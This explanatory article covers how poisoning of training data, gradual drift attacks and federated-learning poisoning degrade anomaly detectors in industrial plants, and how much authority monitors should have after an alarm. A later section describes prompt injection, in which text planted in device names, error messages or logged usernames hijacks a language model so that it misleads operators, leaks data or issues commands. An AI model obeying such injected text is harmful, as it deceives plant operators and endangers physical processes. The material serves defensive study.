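An intruder can falsify a sensor while the plant is collecting training data, or change old readings in the historian. Accidents can do as much damage. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, by Ozbek and colleagues, mentions missing labels, badly aligned attack times and unsafe merging of exported files. If someone records the start of an attack ten minutes late at a plant that takes one reading per second, 600 attack readings are labeled normal. Corrupting the training data doesn't change how the process runs, so operators have no reason to suspect anything.

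A monitor that automatically retrains every week on whatever raised no alarm will also train on every attack it missed. Those attacks can corrupt the training data, so one successful evasion can make the next one easier.

### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage on recordings from the SWaT water plant. They added bad data to the normal training set in three ways:

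- **Random injection** adds readings picked at random from the attacks.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the normal readings.

The bad data made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training set. For most detectors, 1% was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of attack. A reading, here and in the table, means all 44 values at one moment. The researchers then chose each detector's threshold on clean data with labelled attacks and measured F1 on separate clean data. The largest loss in the table is the worst result from the 12 combinations of method and amount.

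| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Largest loss | F1 after that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse its surroundings are compared with those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | How much the angles to 10 neighbours vary | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
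| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | How rare each value is, one sensor at a time | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
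| Clusters | Distance to the nearest large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Robust covariance | Mahalanobis distance from a core of typical readings | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The five detectors with the highest F1 on clean data lost the most. Random injection of 1% into the training data cut the LSTM autoencoder's F1 from 0.881 to about 0.440 and the local outlier factor's from 0.876 to about 0.398. Three detectors ended at 0.20 to 0.22, about what a program that flags everything would score on this data. PCA, the SVM, the histograms and the isolation forest never lost more than 0.068.

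The isolation forest performed no worse when its training data was corrupted, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when that data was clean. PCA looks like the better compromise. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, while the LSTM autoencoder took 140 seconds and needed a graphics processor.

### Why a few readings can do so much harm

The large differences come mostly from how each method represents normal behaviour. Suppose a detector is trained on 10,000 normal readings of a tank's level, all between 500 and 800 millimetres, and an attacker later reports a level of 300. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading, which is at least 200 millimetres, and raises an alarm. If the training data also contains five readings of 300, that distance is zero and the method raises no alarm. The 10,000 normal readings make no difference, because the method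 uses only the five closest readings.

The same five readings barely affect a method that summarises all the data. They move the average by less than 0.2 millimetres, and a histogram still shows 300 as extremely rare. PCA also uses the whole training set to find its main directions, so a small group of odd readings has little influence. An isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 readings. With 1% contamination, each tree contains two or three attack readings on average, and these remain easy to isolate.

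Neural networks fall between these groups. They fit all the data at once but are flexible enough to also learn a small unusual group. The ordinary autoencoder got steadily worse as contamination increased, while the LSTM autoencoder lost half its F1 at the first step.

At low amounts, random injection usually did more harm than targeted injection. The targeted method picked attack readings that already looked fairly normal, so the detectors learned little new from them, while random picks covered many kinds of attack. Feature noise had little effect, but the added errors were only about 15% of each sensor's usual standard deviation, so this result doesn't show what happens when a sensor is consistently wrong by a large amount.

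PCA's good result also applies only to haphazard contamination. Rubinstein and others showed in 2009 that an attacker can distort what PCA learns by designing the bad data for it, as Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment may make contamination look worse than it would be in practice. Most of the detectors used a random split of the recording, so an attack reading injected into the training data could come from one second before a test reading in the same attack. A nearest-neighbour method can then match the test reading to an almost identical one. In a plant, an earlier unnoticed attack would help to hide a repeat of itself, but not necessarily a different attack. The LSTM autoencoder used a stricter split by time, but its injected readings were individual moments joined together, whereas a real attack would leave a continuous recording.

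The researchers recalibrated every threshold on clean data with labelled attacks, which makes the damage look milder. Few plants have such data, and an archive that corrupts the training data may well corrupt the calibration data too. The study also covers only one plant, and the methods were not tuned equally. The team tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM version, but left most of the classical methods at or near their default settings. Unequal tuning can't easily explain the difference between losing 0.05 and losing 0.65, but it could have affected the order within each group.

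### The dilemma of retraining

Training a detector only once, on carefully checked data, would keep out new contamination, but the plant's behavior would gradually stop matching what the detector had learned. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of two recordings from the same testbed. The process had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one. Retraining solved the problem, but continued retraining can also let an attacker influence the detector by tampering with the new data.

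A simplified detector shows why it is hard to allow one without the other. Suppose it stores the usual water level as a single number m and accepts any reading within 20 millimetres of it. Once a week it moves m a tenth of the way towards the latest accepted reading:

new m = m + 0.1 × (reading − m)

An attacker who always reports a level 20 millimetres above m can raise m by 2 millimetres a week, or about 10 centimetres a year, without setting off an alarm. If the normal level really does rise, by d millimetres a week, the gap between the reading and m settles at d / 0.1 millimetres. That gap stays within 20 millimetres only if d is at most 2, so the fastest real rise the detector can follow without an alarm is the same as the fastest rate at which an attacker can raise m undetected.

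Moving m halfway each week would let the detector follow legitimate changes of 10 millimetres a week, but the attacker could then shift it by 10 millimetres a week too. Either cause can produce the same readings, so the detector needs other evidence, such as a second gauge or a work order for a new set point.

### How hard is it to lead a detector astray?

Experiments on real detectors have given conflicting results. In February 2020, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks on SWaT. Ten months later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) used the same plant and the same two general methods of producing false data, but found that poisoning usually worked. This reversal is a good reason to treat any single result on poisoning as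 provisional.

In the later study, the attacker controls one sensor and sends the same false values to the PLC and the detector. The attacker knows the model completely, including when it retrains. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker moves the false readings gradually towards those of the planned attack. The detector adapts to each step that raises no alarm, until the attack itself no longer triggers one.

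The researchers tried this with seven SWaT attacks that falsified a tank level, each against detectors that looked at 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings. A simple method that took the largest steps the detector would accept succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations. A method that calculated how each false reading would change the trained network succeeded in 20. Success required between one and 39 poisoned sequences.

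But each detector monitored only three or four signals, chosen because the attack affected them. A detector that monitored all of SWaT's readings would have more chances to detect a contradiction between them. In many tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. In a plant, feeding in that much data would give staff more time to notice the attack, and ordinary drift could undo some of its effect.

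A recording also doesn't include the plant's reaction to the attack. In a working plant, the PLC responds to the false readings and changes the process, which changes the other sensors' readings. Kravchik and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated chemical plant with 20 controllers. The plant's reactions often revealed the poisoning or caused a shutdown too early. The researchers had to add one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict whether it would shut down.

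With these additions, all four attacks succeeded after four to 11 poisoned sequences. Three raised no alarms, and the fourth raised them only just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator. But the attacker had a great advantage because the researchers could experiment on an exact copy of the plant. They used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack to develop the shutdown predictor. An intruder without such a copy would have to experiment on the real plant and risk discovery each time.

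Knowledge of the detector also mattered. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's residuals by a similar amount. But in the evasion experiments by Erba and colleagues, false readings designed without access to the plant's detector evaded detection by several kinds of network. Using two different networks may therefore protect better against poisoning than against evasion, at least if the attacker has prepared for only one of them.

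Kravchik and colleagues also measured three defences:

- **A lower threshold** forced the attacker to take smaller steps and made some attacks impossible. On SWaT, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a plant with noisier data might have less room.
- **Longer sequences** were usually harder to poison. Looking at 10 to 40 readings instead of one lowered the average F1 on SWaT from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
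- **Two detectors**, one with short sequences and one with long ones, were harder to poison together. For a large attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against the first alone, five against the second and 62 against both. Running two models takes more computing power, and operators have to deal with the false alarms from both.

### Poisoning a shared model

Federated learning exposes a monitor to data from places its operator cannot inspect. Federated averaging puts no limit on the influence of any one participant. Suppose ten gateways have the same amount of data, and nine of them send 0.4 for one weight. The tenth can set the average to 0.9 by sending 5.4.

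An update that extreme is easy to notice, but an attacker may not need to send one or even control a gateway. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, demonstrated this on DÏoT, which some of them had helped to develop. An infected camera or weather station mixes a little malicious traffic into its ordinary traffic. The uncompromised gateway learns the mixture as normal and passes the result on to the other gateways.

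DÏoT raises an alarm only when more than half of the packets in a window look anomalous, so an attacker can add some malicious traffic to the training data without being detected. Across five types of device, malicious traffic could reach about 37% of the volume of normal traffic before triggering an alarm. In a simulation of 100 gateways using traffic from a weather station, 20 gateways had infected devices behind them and malicious traffic was 35% of the normal volume. The shared model failed to flag any of the malicious traffic. It still recognised all normal traffic, so the owners would have noticed nothing. The attack was less successful when at most 5% of the gateways had an infected device.

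Two existing defences failed. One sorted the gateways' models into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. When 25 of 100 models were poisoned, it removed the poisoned ones if malicious traffic was 30% of the normal volume, but not if it was 20%. The other limited the size of each update and added random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded after four rounds, and with the strongest noise, the model recognised only 94.2% of normal traffic, which would give a household many false alarms.

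A later system, *ENTENTE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), had more success with limits on updates. It trained a shared detector on the network logs of large organisations. The attacker in the study copied malicious connections into the training period and enlarged its updates to outweigh the honest ones. Limiting the size of updates kept the attack's success rate below 10% in one of the settings. Without the limit, very large updates could prevent training from finishing.

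The two results are compatible. The attacker in *ENTENTE* relied on oversized updates, which a size limit stops. The poisoned gateways in the DÏoT experiment sent updates of roughly normal size because they were training normally on bad data. A limit also applies to each round separately. If ten gateways take part and none may change a weight by more than 0.1, a malicious one can still shift the average by 0.01 per round, or by 0.5 over 50 rounds if the others' updates don't offset the shift.

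### When honest participants differ

Many defences rely on honest participants sending similar updates, and treat an unusual one as suspicious. The DÏoT experiment gave such defences an advantage because its simulated gateways had similar data. In practice, an honest participant with unusual equipment may also send an unusual update.

The median is a common replacement for the average. In the earlier example, it stays at 0.4 whatever the tenth gateway sends. But if none of the ten gateways is compromised, and three are in homes with a heating system that makes 0.9 the right value, the average is 0.55 and the median is still 0.4. The three homes have no effect on the median, so they may get false alarms whenever the heating comes on.

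Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025) tested several defences in *WeiDetect*, using deliberately uneven data. Twenty participants trained a model to classify ordinary network traffic, and three of them altered some of their examples of one traffic type. The table gives the overall F1 when the three altered 10% of those examples. Krum selects the update closest to the others, a trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values of each weight, and FLAME groups similar updates and limits their size.

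| Method | Dataset 1 (Darknet2020) | Dataset 2 (IDS2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| Plain average | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| Median | 74.8% | 87.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| Krum | 75.5% | 92.7% |
| FLAME | 84.9% | 93.2% |
| WeiDetect | 87.0% | 93.3% |

The median did worse than the plain average on both datasets. It also did worse in every other test where attackers altered examples to target a single type of traffic. A defence that assumes participants are similar can therefore lose more accuracy than it saves. Sameera and colleagues suggest that Krum and a variant of it probably discarded honest updates for the same reason.

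Most of the damage does not show in the overall F1. On the first dataset, recall for the targeted type of traffic fell from 76.1% to 3.6% with plain averaging, while WeiDetect kept it at 74.6%. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which audits encrypted updates from IoT networks, reports accuracy separately for the targeted labels and the others. It also tests similar and dissimilar participants, at an attack rate of 50%. Both practices should be standard for such defences.

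WeiDetect tests each participant's model on a trusted dataset at the server and keeps the models that score best. This took less than a quarter of a second per round, so computing time is no obstacle. The trusted dataset is harder to obtain, because it needs representative traffic from many kinds of homes or plants, and federated learning was supposed to leave that data with its owners. If the dataset contains no traffic from irrigation controllers, a farm's honest model may score badly and be excluded.

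The rankings are also somewhat uncertain. On the first dataset, the plain average did better when three types of traffic were attacked (86.1%) than when only one was (76.0%), which is hard to explain by poisoning alone.

These defences also need an honest majority. *WeiDetect* assumes that at most a third of participants are malicious. If the server trained one model per device type, the television boxes with a factory backdoor would break that assumption, and an honest update would look like the outlier.

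### Protecting the training data

Data provenance means recording where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. Storage would cost little, because SWaT's 51 readings per second, at eight bytes each, would take up about 13 gigabytes a year. A digital signature made when the data arrives can reveal later changes in the historian, but it can't show that a sensor was already sending false values. The larger expense is probably engineers' time comparing the recordings with maintenance logs, incident reports and second gauges. Ozbek and colleagues call for better integrity controls but did not test any, so the cost and benefit in a working plant remain unmeasured.

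A plant can also hold back some carefully checked data and test each new model on it before using it. This data should include attacks that the old model detected, or artificial ones if the plant has no recordings. Kravchik and colleagues designed their poisoning attacks to leave the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged, so a poisoned model would pass a test that used only normal data. Engineers have to renew the test data as the plant changes, and they can't use it for training. The test would still miss poison that hides only an attack missing from the data.

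Comparing each new model with an old, fixed one can expose slow changes that look harmless from week to week. In the simplified tank detector, an engineer could read the gauge on the tank whenever m has moved 40 millimetres from its last verified value. An attacker adding 2 millimetres a week would trigger this check after 20 weeks. Normal drift would trigger it too, so a plant that changes quickly would need more inspections.

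If an inspection finds poisoned data, the plant can return to an earlier model. Keeping old models takes little space, but the right one may be hard to identify. After 20 weeks of gradual poisoning, even last month's model is corrupt, and the last clean one may raise many false alarms because it predates 20 weeks of legitimate changes at the plant. Good records of where the data came from let engineers remove only the suspect data and retrain on the rest.

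Rollback is harder in federated learning because every update after the poisoning started from a shared model that was already corrupted. The server would have to return to the round before the poisoning began and ask the honest participants to train again. To find that round, it needs to keep each participant's past updates, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

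## How much should the AI be allowed to do after an alarm?

Even a monitor trained on clean data produces little more than a score and a time. To respond sensibly, someone has to work out which part of the plant is behaving strangely, and whether it has broken or an intruder has tampered with it. Letting software act alone is risky if it can't answer those questions reliably.

### Finding the manipulated sensor

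An alarm with no further detail leaves an engineer at SWaT with 51 readings to check. Attribution methods rank the readings by how much each contributed to the anomaly score. The simplest method ranks them by residual size. SHAP and LEMNA change the readings many times, record how the detector's output responds, and fit a simpler model to the results. A saliency map uses a network's internal calculations to estimate how much a small change in each reading would change the total error.

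In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested such methods on 67 manipulations of sensors and actuators recorded at SWaT and WADI, and on 89 in a simulated chemical plant. An earlier study had located eight of ten SWaT attacks from the few largest residuals, but the results of this broader test were less encouraging. The table shows how often the manipulated part was near the top when the researchers ranked residuals at the first alarm.

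| Detector | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Linear prediction from each reading's own past | 8% | 23% | 35% |

SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did worse than plain residuals at that moment, largely because of timing. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor. The false value alone did not set off the alarm, but it made the plant shut down its reverse osmosis stage, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds after the attack began. By then, many readings the attacker had not changed also looked abnormal. An alarm in the first few seconds comes too early, because most of the 50 readings in the detector's window date from before the attack.

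For the convolutional network, LEMNA's average ranking of the manipulated part improved from the top 25% to the top 11% when the researchers started the window exactly when the attack began. Nobody knows that time while an attack is under way, but an investigator can look for it later in the historian. Attribution therefore suits an investigation better than an immediate response. Even with the best detector in the table, software that disconnected the top-ranked component as soon as the alarm sounded would have picked the wrong one more than 60% of the time.

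On/off valves and pumps were harder to identify than sensors. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that SHAP and LEMNA are impractical for large water systems because they score readings individually and neglect interactions between sensors and actuators.

Finding the right stage of the plant may be easier than finding the right part. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP to time series and compares the two methods on SWaT. For an attack on a valve in the first stage, ShaTS pointed to a level sensor and SHAP to a flow meter, but both identified the correct stage. For an attack on a valve in the fifth stage, only ShaTS identified the correct stage. Knowing the stage leaves an engineer roughly eight or nine parts to check instead of 51.

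*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ranks sensors by how much the anomaly score falls when their readings are replaced, one sensor at a time, with readings from three normal periods when the rest of the plant looked similar. On SWaT, the top three suspects included 53.7% of the manipulated parts on average, compared with 39.3% for ShaTS and 5.5% for a standard version of SHAP. Picking three of the 51 parts at random would find 5.9%. The detector had an F1 of 0.926, so a monitor can be good at detecting attacks and still poor at locating them. The paper also reports success on data from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, but that data is confidential.

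An imperfect list of suspect parts can still help. Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of 20 parts that missed the culprit in 10% of attacks scored 3.14, while a list of two that missed it in 40% scored 2.00. Fung, Zeng and Bauer later interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) and found that they often struggled to diagnose alarms. AI tools were uncommon, partly because plants collected limited data and staff had little trust in vendors' technology.

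### Breakdown or attack?

Even when the AI correctly identifies the sensor that caused an alarm, that sensor may be worn out rather than under attack. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault may respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. For example, an engineer might replace the sensor while the intruder still has access to the network.

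In the solar and battery systems that Ahsan and colleagues study, teams of analysts spend a long time combining physical measurements with software logs by hand. The researchers' method automates part of this work by tracing a suspicious measurement through the control program to the commands it influenced, then comparing that path with events recorded during the incident. They tried it on five cases, including one designed to show when it gives the wrong answer.

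Measurements from the control room alone are often not enough to tell a fault from an attack. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) explains that the two can have similar effects and mask each other. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put one detector beside the controller and another beside the equipment. Under the assumptions of their model, they proved that faults and falsified data produce different patterns in the two detectors' residuals, but they tested the method only in simulation. An old plant would need extra hardware near its machines to use it.

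*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) used statistical detectors to sort artificial incidents into three causes: a change in the process, a faulty instrument, and data corrupted on the way to the control room. The detectors were right in 90% of 260 incidents. Correctly identifying corrupted data doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary software bugs can corrupt data too. Klymenko has fixed some of these bugs in widely used industrial software, including one that converted large numbers incorrectly.

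### Language models that explain alarms

A large language model can turn a detector's output into a few readable sentences. Klymenko also tested whether such models could diagnose the cause themselves, using either the raw readings or the detectors' evidence with the detectors' conclusions removed.

| Who decides | Correct from the detectors' evidence | Correct from raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detectors | – | 90.0% |
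| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 52.3% | 41.2% |

Llama and the smaller Qwen named the instrument as the cause of almost every incident when they were given only the readings. A program that always gave that answer would score 38%. The detectors had an advantage because Klymenko built them and the benchmark together. The language models were also small and already old when they were tested in October 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

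Klymenko's preferred design leaves the decision to the detectors and has the language model write the explanation. A separate program then checks that the stated cause matches the detectors' decision, that every number appears in the evidence, and that the recommended next step comes from a short list for that cause. If the text fails, the operator receives a standard template instead.

The models passed the check in 1,296 of 1,300 attempts, but an explanation could pass and still be wrong. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every accepted explanation repeated the wrong cause. Klymenko also read 50 accepted explanations and judged four unfaithful to the evidence, such as one that described an abrupt jump as a gradual drift or constant error. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis could be more persuasive than a bare code, so the operator should be able to see the original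 evidence beside it.

Other tests have given language models a larger role. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), an off-the-shelf model sorted Modbus messages into normal and critical about as well as strong conventional classifiers on two public datasets. It also listed the parts of each message behind its decision. The researchers tested these lists by altering the evidence and found that the cited parts often did affect the decision. The lists are therefore useful for an audit, although a list can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. The model also only had to choose between two labels, which is easier than finding the cause of an alarm.

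*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports no false alarms in a run of 1,400 time steps, in which an isolation forest wrongly flagged 273. Fixed rules determined when the system consulted the language model and filtered out physically implausible answers. Two language models gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the rules accounted for much of the performance. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a system that detects anomalies with physical rules alone and makes the language model optional.

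### When text from a device acts as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the data it should analyse as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the two parts and train the model to ignore commands in the data, but they can't guarantee that it always will. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the data that the model treats as an instruction.

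A monitored device supplies text as well as measurements, including its name, error messages and comments in its program. An attacker who controls the device can write all of this text. An attacker who hasn't got in can sometimes add text too, because many systems log the username from a failed login.

The possible damage depends on what the model can do. If it can only read logs and write to the operator, the worst it can do is mislead the operator, for example by describing an attack as routine maintenance. A model that can also send messages outside the plant could leak data, and one that can issue commands could open a valve.

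Read-only access removes the last of these dangers if the database and network enforce it. Instructing the model not to change anything is much weaker, since injected text may override the instruction. Where possible, engineers can also send numbers and fixed codes to the model instead of free text. Klymenko's checks would reject an explanation that named a different cause, but Klymenko did not test them against hostile text.

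For a model that proposes actions, a separate program can reject anything outside a short list, and a person can approve the rest. The person should see the exact command and the device it would affect, because the model's summary may be deceptive. Attackers targeting American controllers since at least March 2026 changed the data on operators' screens, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). An operator who relies on such a screen to check a command may unknowingly approve a harmful one, so dangerous actions need a check against a gauge the attacker can't reach.

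### Advise, isolate or intervene

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | What an attacker gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an operator | Staff time | Tired or distracted staff |
| Isolate a device or connection | Loss of its readings or functions | A way to disconnect useful equipment |
| Change or stop the process | Lost output, and sometimes damage | A way to stop the plant |

Isolation disrupts some systems far more than others. Disconnecting a hijacked camera from the internet does little harm, but disconnecting the level sensor leaves the PLC unable to control the tank. Closing a contractor's remote connection is often a good compromise, because it can shut out an intruder while the plant keeps running. Lamberts and colleagues warn that simply blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack.

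A simple calculation shows when automatic action makes sense. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, C the cost of acting on a false one, and H the harm avoided by acting immediately instead of waiting for a person. Automatic action is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a camera costs its owner $5 in inconvenience, and promptly disconnecting a hijacked one prevents $45 of harm. Disconnecting cameras automatically is then worthwhile if more than 10% of alarms are real. If an unnecessary plant shutdown costs $100,000 and a prompt shutdown during a real attack saves the same amount, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are real. Few detectors come close to that when attacks are rare.

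In other cases, waiting does no harm. In the earlier tank example, the alarm sounded after seven minutes, with the water at 647 millimetres and rising by 6.67 millimetres a minute. If the tank overflows at 800 millimetres, an operator has another 23 minutes. If the operator can check the gauge within ten minutes, nothing is lost by waiting for that check, and an automatic stop would only add false shutdowns.

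Other attacks leave much less time. Booz Allen's AI models took about 16 minutes to get from the edge of a laboratory network to its industrial controls, and a small utility may have nobody on duty at night. Even a staffed plant can respond slowly. SANS's *SEC595*, a page from a security training organisation, attributes delays in real incidents partly to uncertainty over who has the authority to isolate control systems. A plant can decide in advance who has that authority, without using AI.

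Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a program to respond to intrusions automatically because, they note, current guidelines leave most of the response to people. Their emulated plant had three supervisory computers and two water tanks. The program received only counts of network packets and used them to estimate how far an intruder had got. At each step it could do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. Resetting a computer reboots it, renews its passwords and changes its network address, but can interrupt production.

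The program learned by trial and error in simulation, with large penalties for a disrupted tank. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor. Against three types of attack, the better version did almost as well as a program that could see exactly what the intruder had done. This is a good argument for automating some responses, especially resetting a supervisory computer that the process can run without for a few minutes.

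Le and Stadler acknowledge that they did not consider operational safety. For example, resetting a real tank halfway through a chemical treatment may be dangerous. The attackers in their test also followed fixed strategies, so none learned what triggers a reset and used that knowledge to disrupt the plant.

### Provoking a shutdown

Setting off an alarm is usually much easier than evading one, because almost any implausible reading will trigger it. If the alarm stops the plant automatically, an attacker may cause an outage with a single false reading, without access to a pump or valve.

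Conventional automation already has this weakness. The false chemical reading at SWaT shut down the reverse osmosis stage with no learned monitor involved. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes how an attacker could forge messages from level sensors in storage tanks to trigger an emergency response, such as halting a production line. A learned monitor that can order a shutdown adds many more triggers, since an unusual combination of harmless values may be enough to cause one. Engineers can list the triggers in advance when the limits are fixed, but they may not be able to do so for a learned monitor.

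This also changes the calculation above, which treats p as a fixed property of the detector. An attacker can lower p by triggering as many false alarms as needed. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch subtle attacks makes false alarms even easier to trigger.

Attackers can also abuse alarms that only advise an operator. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that attackers could create false alarms until operators stop taking them seriously, then launch the real attack. An alarm that nobody can check may also force a shutdown, even though a person makes the final decision. SecurityWeek describes a risk assessment for a new system to monitor mooring lines. Everyone considered the system uncritical because the site had managed without the old one for six years. Then someone asked what they would do if it reported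 that three lines were failing and a quick inspection could neither confirm nor rule it out.

Automatic responses are safer if they are reversible and expire after a few minutes unless a person extends them. Limiting how often they can run would stop an attacker from triggering one repeatedly. Requiring a matching reading from a second, separately wired sensor before the process stops would make it harder for an attacker to trigger a false shutdown, but it would also delay the response to some real attacks.

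### Safety systems that don't rely on the model

Plants with serious hazards usually have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, controller and shut-off valves. The float switch that closes the tank's inlet at 750 millimetres works on the same principle. It closes the inlet whether an attacker, a stuck sensor or a programming error caused the high level, so the difficult diagnosis can wait until the tank is safe.

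Engineers design these systems to a stated reliability. Under the international standards, a function at the lowest safety level must fail less than once in every ten times the plant needs it, at the next level less than once in 100, and at the third less than once in 1,000. Engineers estimate the failure rate from component data and test the equipment regularly to confirm that it works. GeCo missed 14% of the attacks on SWaT, and no one can calculate how often a learned monitor will miss an attack unlike those in its tests. Detecting attacks is a different task from detecting high water, but the gap shows why a monitor is a poor substitute for these systems.

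Many safety systems use three sensors and act when two agree. Suppose each has a 1% chance of falsely reporting high water during some period. A single sensor would then cause an unnecessary shutdown 1% of the time. The chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to sensors that fail to notice real high water. It holds only if the sensors fail independently, which they won't if they share a network that an intruder controls.

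Attackers have also targeted safety systems. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software called Triton on its safety controllers. The controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, which led investigators to discover the attack. A safety system therefore needs its own protected network, and an AI monitor should not be able to change its limits or bypass it. The monitor can receive copies of the safety system's readings through a one-way link.

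A safety system covers only the hazards engineers have anticipated, and acts only when the process is close to a limit. It won't detect an intruder who is exploring the network or slowly wearing out a pump. A monitor may detect both, usually with enough time for a person to investigate. Stopping equipment isn't always safe, since shutting off a cooling pump can cause the accident the operator wants to avoid.

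### The 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries are similarly cautious in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because it can invent plausible but false information. They don't object to language models in other roles, such as analysing exported data.

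The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system lasting access to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI server then has no open route to the controllers. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should decide in advance when poor results warrant switching back to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI may erode those skills. In a summary published the same day, the NSA (2025) told operators to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

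The advice on language models would remain sensible even if newer models diagnosed faults far better than those Klymenko tested. A more accurate model can still receive false readings or hostile text, and engineers can't test its responses as thoroughly as they can test a level switch.

One-way data flow out of a plant conflicts with fast automatic response, because an AI system that can't reach into the plant can't isolate a device there. Operators who want both could install a small local program that accepts requests over a tightly restricted channel and carries out only a few approved actions, such as closing a remote connection. That channel would be an exception to the one-way rule, so it would need its own protection.

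The guidance is voluntary and leaves much of the detail to operators. It sets no limit on the number of false alarms or the time allowed for human approval. It lists prompt injection as a risk but offers no specific defence against it. The agencies also call it an open question whether tools that explain AI decisions are adequate for OT. The results on SWaT suggest that such tools can help an engineer start an investigation but can't yet justify an automatic response.

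Standards don't fill these gaps. CISA and its partners say that current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT. They point to three documents from ETSI, a European standards organisation. One sets baseline security requirements for AI, one explains how to apply them, and one covers the security of the data supply chain. These documents can help a plant protect its model and training data, but they don't help it decide whether the model may stop a pump.

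The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a monitor that only reports intrusions would probably not count as high-risk. If the operator later lets the same monitor shut a valve to prevent an overflow, that exclusion may no longer apply.
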